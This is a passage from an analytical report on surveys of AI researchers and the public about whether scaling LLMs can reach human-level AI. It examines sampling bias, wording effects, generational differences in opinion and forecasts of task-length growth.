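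| Højer and colleagues | November 2024–January 2025 | 303 | Future systems using similar technology will be intelligent | 40% agree | The extended-system claim, loosely |

### What AAAI's 76% measures

AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question comes close to the scaling-alone claim, but we can't tell how many of these people also reject the extended-system claim, because the wording doesn't specify whether better memory and tools count as scaling up. Some people also use "unlikely" for a 30% chance and others for a 3% chance, so the 76% probably includes researchers who take the possibility quite seriously.

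According to AAAI, 475 people took the survey. About 20% were students, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America, with about a fifth each in Asia and Europe. The engineers who train the largest models work at companies, so they could only have been a small minority of respondents.

If AAAI had drawn its 475 respondents at random from a large population, the usual 95% margin of error would be

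1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 475) ≈ 0.038

or about 4 percentage points. In 95 out of 100 such samples, the result would be within 4 points of the true share. The margin may be somewhat larger in practice, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. In the chapter on ethics, percentages such as 49.38% and 71.88% are exact fractions of 160, which suggests that about 160 people answered there. Live Science treated the 76% as a share of all 475. If the questions on AGI attracted as many people as those on reasoning, the margin would be about 5 points, and if they attracted as few as those on embodied AI, about 7. Even then, a clear majority of those who answered doubted scaling.

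However, the formula covers only random sampling error, not the bias that arises when some groups are more likely to respond than others. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 AI researchers doubt scaling, and that 10% of the doubters fill in the survey but only 5% of the others. Then 60 doubters and 20 others respond, and the published figure is 75% instead of 60%. Ten times as many respondents would shrink the sampling error to about 1 point, but the result would still be 15 points too high. An even split would appear as 76% only if doubters were about three times as likely as the others to respond. That would be a large difference, but nobody can rule it out, because AAAI's respondents were not a random sample.

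The bias could be in either direction. AAAI has many members who work on logic, planning and search, and they have professional reasons to think that neural networks need to be supplemented with other methods. But people who volunteer to answer questions about AGI may take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do.

Self-selection also affects much bigger surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% finished it, and after checks for consent the final sample was 4.3% of those invited. They assume there was some self-selection. Grace and colleagues compared response rates in their survey and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This reduces the concern about bias from traits such as place of work, but they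 couldn't compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't.

AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%. This is weaker support for Marcus than it looks, because only 24.8% said 75% or more, and the other 37% chose at least 50% but less than 75%. The published figures suggest a scale in steps of 25, which would make 50% the middle option, and people often choose the middle when they are unsure. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. A respondent could call an LLM that writes and runs its own programs 10% symbolic or 90%. The answers therefore fit either the extended-system claim or the component claim, as Marcus's own remedy does.

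### What NLP researchers believed in 2022, and what they thought others believed

The NLP Community Metasurvey took place before ChatGPT, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. But unlike the AAAI survey, it also asked researchers to predict each other's answers.

Only 17% agreed with their statement that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve *any* important practical problem in NLP. The statement allowed for any computing power and data that "could come to exist this century", but a researcher who expected scaling to solve everything except translation for languages with a few hundred speakers would still have had to disagree.

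57% agreed with a different statement, that recent large-scale models were "significant steps toward the development of AGI". At least about 40% of respondents must therefore have accepted the second statement and rejected the first, though the figure is approximate because people could decline to take a side. They saw large models as progress towards AGI but did not think that scaling would be enough even within NLP. This is the best survey evidence that the middle positions, the extended-system and component claims, had real support, but it doesn't show how much support each one had. The organisers also deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use whatever meaning they thought the research community should use.

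The survey targeted people who had published at least two papers in the main NLP venues over the previous three years. The organisers counted 6,323 such people, of whom 327, about 5%, completed it. Many found it on Twitter. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society.

This imbalance affects some results. Overall, 51% of respondents said that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", but the share was 61% among Americans and only 31% among Europeans. If Americans had made up 35% of the sample, and the rates of agreement among Americans and non-Americans had stayed the same, about 46% of respondents would have agreed and a small majority would have disagreed.

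The organisers also asked respondents to predict what share of respondents would agree with each statement. People chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the organisers averaged the midpoints. The average prediction for the scaling statement was 47%, which is 30 points above the actual 17% and the largest gap for any statement in the survey.

On average, researchers predicted a nearly even split on scaling (47% in favour), not a consensus for it. Picking one of the five ranges at random would give a similar average of 50%. Individual predictions also varied a lot, so ignorance probably explains part of the error.

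Respondents did think that their field leaned further towards scaling than it did, and guessing out of ignorance doesn't explain all of their error. Half of them thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and about half said the same of built-in assumptions designed by experts. A guess of 50% would have been about right both times, but respondents underestimated the support for these views by 12 to 19 points. They also expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular answer to a question about where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, but more people chose better problem formulation and task design.

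An unrepresentative sample probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the predicted 47% and the 17% who agreed. If 47% of all NLP researchers had agreed with the statement, opponents would have had to be more than four times as likely as supporters to take the survey to produce that result. A smaller difference in response rates is plausible.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* suggests that the popular discussion of scaling did not represent the views of the community. This fits the timing of the survey, which came soon after Google announced PaLM, a very large language model. Researchers who follow such news see far more of the people who build big models than of those who quietly doubt them. The 5% of respondents who felt completely confident in their predictions made slightly larger errors, averaged over all the questions, than those who felt only slightly confident.

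Such mistakes can waste effort. A doctoral student who believed in 2022 that half her field trusted scaling might have spent two pages of a paper defending a doubt that five in six of her readers already shared. The mistakes also make it risky to rely on a researcher's impression of what "most people in the field" think, even when the researcher knows the technology well.

We don't know whether the misperception still exists. Two and a half years later, Højer and colleagues asked a related question about whether researchers thought their peers shared their notion of intelligence. About 45% thought more of their peers would agree than disagree, 35% were unsure, and 20% thought they were in the minority. But respondents didn't have to predict a percentage, so we can't calculate how far off they were.

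### Intelligent is not the same as human-level

Højer and colleagues asked researchers, "Do you agree that current LLM-based systems are intelligent?" They reached people through mailing lists, research groups, Bluesky and LinkedIn, so nobody can calculate a response rate. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't complete it, and many of them stopped just before the question asking what intelligence is.

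| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current LLM-based systems are intelligent | 3% | 27% | 40% | 31% |
| Future systems based on similar technology will be | 7% | 33% | 44% | 16% |

(The two shares that agree about current systems add up to 30% because of rounding. The exact total is closer to 29%.)

Strong disagreement halves between the two rows, which is the main change. Some people moved to plain disagreement and others became optimists. Højer and colleagues point out that the move to plain disagreement may only show a reluctance to make firm predictions. Students and postdocs were less sceptical about current systems than senior researchers were, but the groups' views on future systems did not differ significantly.

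Neither question tests one of the four claims directly. The bar for intelligence can be much lower than human level. When the same respondents marked which animals and machines on a list they considered intelligent, the share who marked current LLM-based systems fell between the shares for ants and amoebas. Someone who considers ants intelligent can expect future LLMs to be intelligent too, without expecting them to be able to run a company. The bar can also be higher, or at least different. Among respondents, 23% considered being situated in a physical environment part of what intelligence means, and some commented that it requires consciousness or being alive. Someone with such a view could answer "disagree" even if an LLM-based system could do every office job.

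The respondents' most common criteria for intelligence were generalisation (86%), adaptability (83%) and reasoning (83%), and between 54% and 59% said that current systems lacked each of these, which helps explain the scepticism. They answered around the turn of 2025, when reasoning models were new. Most (62%) also said that no existing test measures intelligence adequately, although 37% accepted tests of generalisation, the category that includes Chollet's ARC. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 may have made some of that 37% less sceptical, but probably not many of the others.

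### Why people who doubt scaling still expect human-level AI

Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. In a later AI Impacts survey, published in September 2026, the date was 2042. Both results are compatible with AAAI's 76%, because the HLMI question was about when machines will be able to do every task, regardless of how.

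Marta, the hypothetical translation researcher, gave scaling alone a 10% chance of being the route to human-level AI. Suppose she also thinks there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and that no route is faster than another. Then 5 of those 50 percentage points come from scaling alone and 45 from all the other routes. She could honestly tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to produce AGI and tell AI Impacts that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047.

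Someone who thinks LLMs have no chance of reaching human-level AI can still accept a 50% chance of it by 2047. Over the 24 years from 2023, that requires a 2.8% chance each year that someone completes a working system based on new ideas. For 2042, counting from 2026, the chance has to be about 4.2% a year. Neither rate seems absurd, since deep learning went from a minority interest to the dominant method in AI in about a decade.

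The argument is weaker for early dates. The 2023 respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, only four years away. New ideas usually take longer than that to become a finished product, so most of this 10% is presumably the chance of reaching HLMI with the methods of 2023 or close relatives of them. That is still consistent with AAAI's result, since a 10% chance is "unlikely". *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) makes a similar inference from a poll at a research workshop that year. It suggests that participants who expect AGI within a year or two think only incremental improvements are missing, and that those who expect to wait more than two decades may doubt the current approach. This is sensible at the two extremes, but an answer of "fifteen years" is very weak evidence of what someone thinks of LLMs.

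O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI or specifying a date, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The answers don't show which method respondents expect to work, since a supporter of LeCun could agree because he expects world models to succeed in 2060. People who disagreed were more likely to name hype as their main worry about AI (10%, against 2% of those who agreed), so the question does seem to measure a general attitude towards the field.

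O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and think asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. This is partly fair, because Grace and colleagues produced the date of 2047 by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaging the curves. If half the respondents gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half 10%, the average would be 50%, although nobody thought the odds were even. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts were similarly divided over whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter at around 30% or lower.

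But a question about whether AGI is "inevitable" also calls for a forecast, and a vaguer one than a probability. If researchers ask for probabilities and publish the answers, readers can see how much the forecasts vary. Grace and colleagues did this by plotting a random selection of individual forecasts.

### How much the wording matters

The 2023 survey also included a question about full automation of labour, and the answers gave a date of 2116. The two dates have been far apart in every round.

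| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Besides the difference between "tasks" and "occupations", Grace and colleagues mention two features of the questions that might explain the gap. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents also had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

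The last of these steps could matter a great deal. A respondent might decide that midwives will be among the last occupations to be automated and that no machine will be able to replace them before 2100. She then can't consistently give an earlier date for all occupations. The HLMI question doesn't require her to consider the hardest case, so she may picture a typical office task and say 2045. This would explain the direction of the gap, though nobody has tested it by asking about the hardest *task* first.

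The date of 2116 is also less reliable than it looks. The survey asked half the respondents to give probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Because 2116 was 93 years ahead, far beyond the last of these, the estimates for this half depend on the shape of the curve that the researchers fitted to their answers.

The other half were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated the number of years until each. For HLMI, people who estimated years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people who estimated probabilities put it 34 years away. The two questions are logically equivalent, and the published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers, which were around 2040 and 2057. One possible reason for the gap is that asking what will be true in 50 years makes 50 years seem a reasonable time to wait.

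As a third method, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolated from their answers. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for full automation. This gives the HLMI date some support from a different kind of question, but the 13-year drop in that date between 2022 and 2023 is hard to interpret. Over the same period, predictions for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' general sense of where AI was heading much more than their view of any particular task. Another possibility is that answers to very broad questions aren't very stable.

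Two autumn 2023 surveys can also differ because of what respondents were asked. Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports that, of 231 experts and analysts, 45% thought a scientific *consensus* by 2040 that AGI had been achieved was likely, 49% thought it unlikely and 6% didn't know. A respondent who expected AGI in 2035 could still have answered "unlikely" because she expected scientists to argue about it for another decade. The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI suggests that this expectation would have been reasonable.

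The people who run a survey can misinterpret its results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average prediction was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post about the panel, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of the rapid scenario, then corrected its report after criticism.

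The same average prediction can reflect very different expectations. If every expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, the average prediction is 23%, and they all think there is no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The average is also 23% if every expert sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The experts expect lasting disagreement in the first case and a clear answer in the second. The NLP meta-questions avoid this problem because the organisers published the actual share next to the predicted one.

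### No repeat of the scaling question in 2026

No survey fielded in 2026 seems to have repeated AAAI's question. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 report on timelines has the same limitation as the HLMI questions, because it concerns when AGI will arrive. Some of the evidence is also older than its publication date suggests. O'Donovan and colleagues collected researchers' answers in the summer of 2024 and published them in March 2026, and the journal version of the 2023 AI Impacts survey came out in October 2025.

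AAAI's panel finished in spring 2025, so its respondents had seen, at most, the first reasoning models. Models' time horizons on METR's tasks have since grown from about an hour to at least 16 hours. Many of the same researchers would probably be more optimistic about LLM-based systems today. Their views on scaling are harder to guess, because much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and better tools.

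A new survey could separate the two opinions fairly easily. Half the respondents would get AAAI's original wording, so their answers could be compared with the 2025 results. The other half would get a list of what counts as a current approach, including reinforcement learning, tools and a file of notes, and would give a probability as a percentage instead of choosing a label such as "unlikely".

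## Whether younger researchers hold different views

Students and postdocs are somewhat more willing than senior researchers to call today's language models intelligent. There is much less evidence that they expect more from the technology in future, and the evidence on both points is thin. One survey found a difference by career stage, and two others found little or none. None of the three can separate the effects of age, seniority and time in the field.

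### Students, postdocs and senior researchers

Højer and colleagues asked their 303 respondents about their career stage and their opinion of LLMs. About 56% of the students, 48% of the postdocs and 23% of the senior researchers agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent.

That looks like a generational divide, but the statistic that goes with it is small: Cramér's V = 0.164. V measures how closely two sets of categories are linked. It is 0 if people at every career stage give the same mix of answers, and 1 if the link is as strong as it could possibly be. The formula is

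V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

In this formula, n is the number of people, and k is the number of career stages or the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the actual counts are from those expected if career stage made no difference. The 300 people chose among four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". If the test compared at least four career stages and kept all four answers separate, k is 4 and χ² is about 24. But with five or six career stages, random variation alone would produce a χ² of 12 to 15 on average, which corresponds to a V of about 0.12, not far below the observed 0.164.

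Career stage only weakly predicts what any one researcher thinks. Without other information, the best guess for every respondent would be "disagree", which would be right about 71% of the time. Knowing everyone's career stage would change the guess only for students, since even postdocs were slightly more likely to disagree. If students made up 15% of the sample, this would raise the accuracy to about 73%.

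The p-value is 0.033, so if career stage made no difference, a link at least this strong would turn up in about one survey in thirty. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Højer and colleagues collected six background facts about each person (research area, career stage, sector, region of origin, region of work and gender). Six independent tests have a 26% chance of producing at least one "significant" result even if all six factors are irrelevant. A common correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which would raise it to about 0.2 for career stage. The effect of research area, with a p-value of 0.001, would still be significant after the same correction.

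The percentages also imply that the sample included oddly few students and postdocs. Only 29% of all respondents called current systems intelligent. If 23% of senior researchers did, and about 52% of students and postdocs combined, then students and postdocs can have made up only about a fifth of the sample, or some 60 people. Everyone else, including junior faculty and junior industry staff, must have been about as sceptical as the senior researchers. By comparison, PhD students alone made up a third of the respondents in the 2022 survey of NLP researchers.

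If PhD students had also been a third of this sample, and 56% of them had agreed, only about 16% of the other respondents could have agreed. That is hard to reconcile with the 23% of senior researchers and 48% of postdocs who did. So either few students took part, or the 56% covers only some of them. The questionnaire listed research students separately from master's and bachelor's students, but the paper doesn't give the size of each group or define "students" for the 56% figure. The responses are public, so a recount could settle this.

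Small groups would make the figures very uncertain. If 56% of 30 students gave an answer, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 74%.

Part of the gap may also come from different definitions of "intelligent". Researchers at different career stages mostly agreed about what intelligence requires, but students were less likely than others to include interaction with an environment, and postdocs were less likely to include having a place in the physical world. A chatbot can more easily meet a definition without those requirements. A student and a professor could therefore have the same opinion of what ChatGPT can do and still give different answers.

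### No clear difference about future systems

In the same survey, Højer and colleagues asked whether future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent, a question much closer to the dispute over whether LLMs can reach human-level AI. They found no significant differences among demographic groups on this question.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the groups think alike, especially when some of them are small. Anyone who had just called current systems intelligent also had no sensible way to answer the question, because it began, "If current LLM-based systems do not satisfy your criteria for intelligence", and then asked about future ones. More of the students and postdocs were in that position. Nine fewer people answered this question than the one about current systems, so most of those affected must have answered anyway, and we don't know what they meant.

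Still, if students had far more faith than professors in where LLMs are heading, we would expect their answers here to differ, as they did between respondents with different research goals. People who aimed to build intelligent technology were more likely to call current systems intelligent (V = 0.208) and to expect future ones to be intelligent (V = 0.216). It is unclear whether the goal or the belief came first, because people who think machines can be intelligent have more reason to try to build one.

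### What two other surveys could have detected

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* lists the ten strongest correlations between respondents' backgrounds and their opinions, and none involves seniority. The strongest, at −0.25, is that people in industry were less likely to say that private firms have too much influence on the field. Most of the others involve gender, country or sector.

This is weaker evidence of agreement between generations than it seems. The tenth correlation on the list is 0.19, so seniority could have correlated with the statement on scaling at nearly 0.19 and still have missed the list. If the answers are treated as yes or no, a correlation of that size would allow 27% of PhD students to agree that scaling can solve any important NLP problem, against 12% of everyone else. Those rates average to the 17% that the survey found overall.

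Nor did the survey have enough people to detect moderate differences reliably. The number needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of agreement in the two groups. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 17% and 27%, n is about 265. The survey had about 134 faculty and senior managers and 108 PhD students, so its chance of detecting such a gap was only about 46%.

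| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection, if one group agrees at 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers and PhD students | 134 and 108 | about 16 points |
| Two groups by year of first publication | about 65 each | about 21 points |
| Sample needed for a 10-point gap | 265 each | 10 points |

The second row matters because the organisers also asked when respondents first published NLP research. About a fifth had done so before 2009, and another fifth in 2018 or 2019. Comparing those two groups would come closest to comparing generations, but it could reliably detect only a very large difference.

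The organisers also looked for opinions that tend to go together. The most prominent cluster, which they named "Scaling Maximalism", includes the beliefs that language models can understand language and that the field does not put too much emphasis on scale. No demographic characteristic was among the features most strongly associated with it. Having published more than 20 papers was among those features for a smaller cluster, "Jaded Empiricism", whose members tend to think that most NLP research has dubious scientific value. Experience seems to have been linked more to doubts about the value of NLP research than to any view of scaling.

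Even a hidden gap would hardly change the overall result. Students made up 35% of the respondents but 53% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, partly because the organisers wrote personally to hundreds of prolific authors. If 27% of students and 12% of the others agreed about scaling, raising the students' share to 53% would lift total agreement from 17% to 20%. (The membership is only a rough guide, since many student members had not published enough to qualify for the survey.)

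Grace and colleagues tested whether forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depend on a researcher's time in the field or number of citations, and found no significant effect of either. Again the groups were small, with respondents divided into quarters of 36 to 65 people. With 50 people per group, a comparison would reliably detect a difference of 40% versus 67% on a yes-or-no question, but not 40% versus 50%. HLMI forecasts are also only indirect evidence about LLMs.

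Other factors affected the forecasts much more than seniority appeared to. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those who had studied elsewhere. The average forecast also moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after a year of news and new models.

Whether a generation gap appears can also depend on how seniority is measured. Grace and colleagues asked about the risk that HLMI would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. Overall, 58% of respondents gave this at least a 5% chance. The share was 48% among those with 20 or more years in their field, but 56% among those with over 10,000 citations.

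### Age, career stage and cohort

Age, career stage and year of entry into the field usually go together, but not always. A 45-year-old who leaves banking to start a doctorate in machine learning is older than many professors, but junior to all of them and new to the field. The three would also affect opinions for different reasons. Older people might be slower to change their minds. Professors might defend the methods they are known for. People who entered the field in 2020 might trust scaling because it was working when they learned the subject, and might keep that view for the rest of their careers, which would be a cohort effect. Højer and colleagues asked about career stage, not age, so their result can support claims about "young" researchers only indirectly.

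A single survey cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of cohort, because everyone who entered the field in 2005 has 20 years of experience in 2025. A second survey helps less than one might expect. The figures in the following invented example are the percentages of researchers who doubt that LLMs can reach human-level AI.

| Year of entry | 2025 survey | 2035, if only experience matters | 2035, if only year of entry matters | 2035, if experience matters and better models persuade everyone |
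|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 70% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 2015 | 50% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 2025 | 30% | 50% | 30% | 30% |

In the third column, each year of experience adds two points of doubt. In the fourth, people never change their minds, and each new cohort starts out less doubtful than the last. These two explanations predict different results in the 2035 survey. In the final column, experience still adds two points a year, but improvements in the technology lower everyone's doubt by two points a year, so the results are identical to those of the pure cohort effect in the fourth column. Repeating the survey cannot remove this ambiguity without further assumptions, because experience always equals the survey year minus the year of entry.

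The final column matters in practice for LLMs, because the change in HLMI forecasts between 2022 and 2023 shows that events can shift views across the whole field at once. A survey could make some progress by comparing people who entered the field in the same year but now differ in seniority. If professors and junior researchers from the same cohort disagreed, their year of entry could not explain it.

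### Who joins the field and who leaves

Generations can also differ in opinion because different people join the field, even if nobody changes their mind and experience has no effect. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, counted 715 authors at the main NLP venues in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, with the number of first-time authors growing exponentially since the mid-2010s. A student who chose NLP in 1995 might have loved grammar, while one who chose it in 2023 had probably used ChatGPT first. If 1,000 researchers, 30% of them optimistic about LLMs, gain 1,000 new colleagues of whom 60% are optimistic, the field will look divided by generation and the share of optimists will rise to 45% without anyone changing their mind.

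One researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues described peers from linguistics departments who had left NLP because its focus on machine learning alienated them. Such departures would make the older researchers who remain more favourable to LLMs than their generation once was, and so narrow the gap between them and younger researchers.

Departures to industry could widen the gap between students and professors. Most respondents in the survey by Højer and colleagues worked or studied in academia. An optimistic student who takes a job at an AI company may stop reading academic mailing lists, while a sceptical student stays and becomes a professor. For selection alone to turn a group with 56% optimists into one with 23%, sceptics would have to be about four times as likely as optimists to remain within the survey's reach. That seems too large a difference, but selection could account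 for part of the gap.

### Other differences between students and professors

Research area is the most obvious rival explanation. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, about 45% of cognitive scientists called current systems intelligent, compared with about 27% of those who gave "AI" as their area and 14% of computational linguists. If 80% of senior researchers were computational linguists and 20% were cognitive scientists, with the proportions reversed among students, then 20% of senior researchers and 39% of students would call LLMs intelligent. This 19-point gap would appear even if students and senior researchers in the same area held the same views. The real mix is surely less extreme, and the published tests consider one factor at a time, so they don't show how much of the gap would remain among people in the same area.

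The p-values are a better guide than V for comparing research area with career stage, and they show stronger evidence of a link with research area. V is also higher for research area, at 0.270 against 0.164, but V tends to be higher when there are more categories, and the survey offered 15 research areas. With that many areas and 300 people, random variation alone would give a V of about 0.2.

Sector may also affect comparisons between generations. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, nearly all the PhD students were in academia, while about a quarter of the senior group were managers, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing academia with a mix of academia and industry. Among academics, 82% agreed that private firms have too much influence, compared with 58% of people in industry. Gender can have a similar effect. In the survey, 65% of women thought that explicit linguistic structure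 would be necessary for some important problems, compared with 42% of men. If the share of women differs between generations, some of this gender difference will look like a difference between generations.

Students might also use LLMs more than professors do. A doctoral student who writes code with an AI agent every day sees it succeed at tasks that a professor only reads about, but she also sees it make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file. Either experience could shape her opinion. Andrej Karpathy, already an experienced programmer, became much more positive about coding agents after using better ones. Højer and colleagues did not ask how often people used LLMs, so their data can't separate the effect of use from the effect of career stage. Their survey also closed in January 2025, before most of today's coding agents existed.

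A more useful survey would record each respondent's research area, sector, gender, use of LLMs and year of entry into the field, so that analysts could compare people who differ in only one of these. That takes a large sample. If 600 respondents split evenly into students and senior researchers, and then into three research areas and two levels of LLM use, each comparison would be between about 50 students and 50 senior researchers.

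### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. People sometimes apply this idea, known as Planck's principle, to older sceptics of LLMs.

Historical tests give limited support to the idea that younger scientists accept new theories more readily. A 1978 study by David Hull and two colleagues examined how 67 British scientists responded to Darwin's theory of evolution. Older scientists were somewhat less likely to accept it in the first ten years, but age explained less than 10% of the variation. Older scientists who did accept it did so as quickly as younger ones. The gap reported by Højer and colleagues is similar in size. If students and postdocs made up a fifth of the sample, being one would explain about 7% of the variation in whether people called LLMs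 intelligent.

In 2019, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues examined what happened to research areas in the life sciences after 452 eminent scientists died while still active. The scientists' former collaborators published less in those areas, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This suggests that a dominant figure can keep competitors out of an area. The study measured who published, not what anyone believed, so it does not show that the dominant figures were wrong or that older people have fixed opinions.

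Even if Planck was right, his principle does not clearly favour either side in the dispute over LLMs. Scaling was the new idea around 2020, but it has since become the basis of the industry. The people now proposing to replace it include Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who both began their research well before most of today's students were born. By Planck's reasoning, faith in LLMs could be the established view that disappears as its supporters die.

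### What earlier shifts of method were like

The interviews by Gururaja and colleagues give a better idea of how career stage might matter. Between November 2022 and May 2023, they spoke to 26 NLP researchers. About two thirds were in academia, and these academics were split almost evenly between early, middle and late career. The sample was chosen for variety and is too small for percentages to mean much. But many of the interviewees had lived through earlier changes in the field, from hand-written rules to statistical methods, and later to neural networks and large pretrained models.

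Interviewees described a cycle. After an important paper appears, a wave of work applies the new method to one task after another. One interviewee called this "land grab stuff". Such projects are quick and likely to succeed, and some people had done them early in their careers as insurance against riskier long-term work. Once the easy results run out, researchers turn to what is wrong with the method, until one of them finds a better method and the cycle begins again.

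These incentives could produce a gap between students and professors even if they held the same beliefs. Students who need three papers to graduate benefit from showing what LLMs can do, while professors with permanent jobs can spend years on what LLMs can't do. One mid-career interviewee no longer wanted to "just push numbers" on standard tests and was happy to leave that to graduate students. After a few years, each group may come to believe the view its own work supports.

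Peer review might reinforce this. A senior researcher in industry complained that most reviewers are now junior people who haven't seen the effort behind earlier work. Another interviewee said that anyone who tries to break with the dominant approach gets bad reviews, which can be "fatal these days". If that is true, dissent is riskier for a student than for a professor, and some young researchers may express more enthusiasm than they feel. An anonymous survey should reduce this pressure, but it can't change how the pressure has already affected what students chose to learn.

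The interviewees' views on scale did not divide neatly by seniority. Some described building bigger models as a reliable recipe that took little imagination. A minority thought the latest models were different because new abilities emerged with scale, whereas earlier efforts had brought diminishing returns. The quote for this minority view comes from the same mid-career researcher who wanted to leave number-pushing to the students.

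Long experience can make researchers either more or less doubtful about LLMs. Those who have seen several dominant methods replaced by better ones have good reason to doubt that the current method is the last. But older interviewees remembered that funders had lost interest in neural networks until about 2011 because the networks did not do well on the tests of the time. A professor who dismissed neural networks then might now hesitate to say what LLMs will never do.

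### Why famous examples settle nothing

Well-known examples can be chosen to suggest either that younger people in the field are more optimistic about LLMs or that they are more skeptical. LeCun, a skeptic, is in his mid-sixties, while Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both optimists, are more than twenty years younger. But Geoffrey Hinton, who defends LLMs, is in his late seventies, and François Chollet, who became known for doubting scaling, is about forty years younger.

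Famous people are also an unrepresentative sample. Journalists quote them because they hold strong views and can defend them, and many have companies or reputations at stake. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio come from the same field and roughly the same scientific generation, so neither field nor generation explains why LeCun's views differ so much from those of the other two.

Pairs of ordinary researchers picked at random would not be much more informative. If the figures from Højer and colleagues are right, a random senior researcher and a random student or postdoc will agree about half the time on whether current LLMs are intelligent. In 40% of pairs only the junior researcher will call them intelligent, and in about 11% only the senior one will.

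## What non-experts believe and how press coverage affects opinion

Members of the public expect less of AI than experts do on most questions about its present or future abilities, with exceptions such as whether AI will come to think for itself. They also like the prospect of more AI much less. Calling the public more or less "optimistic" than experts therefore means little unless the question is specified. Researchers know less about where these beliefs come from. Experiments show that a five-minute video can change what people think an LLM is like, but they don't establish that the press shapes opinion on whether LLMs can reach human-level AI.

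### When the public expects more capable AI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. It also asked how long a task a model could do at that success rate by the end of 2026, and how much AI would matter to society by 2040. The last question used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

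| | Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 50% chance of eight-hour tasks by | Average expected impact by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7.89 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 7.25 |

The three groups nearly agreed in their forecasts for the end of 2026. They all expected the best model's task length to at least double from 1.5 hours, its level when the survey opened. But their forecasts of when models would reach eight-hour tasks differed by up to nine years.

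The public's two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours to 3 is one doubling, and the median forecast was that it would take about eight months. Going from 3 hours to 8 is less than one and a half doublings, but the median forecast was roughly another ten years. People may have based their first answer on a recent published number and their second on how far off very capable AI feels.

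Experts expected a slowdown too. Three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do three-hour tasks, to its chart. If task length doubled every seven months, close to METR's average since 2019, models would go from three-hour to eight-hour tasks in about ten months. Even the superforecasters' date of 2028 was later than that trend implies. The group furthest from the technology expected the least progress, and probably underestimated it.

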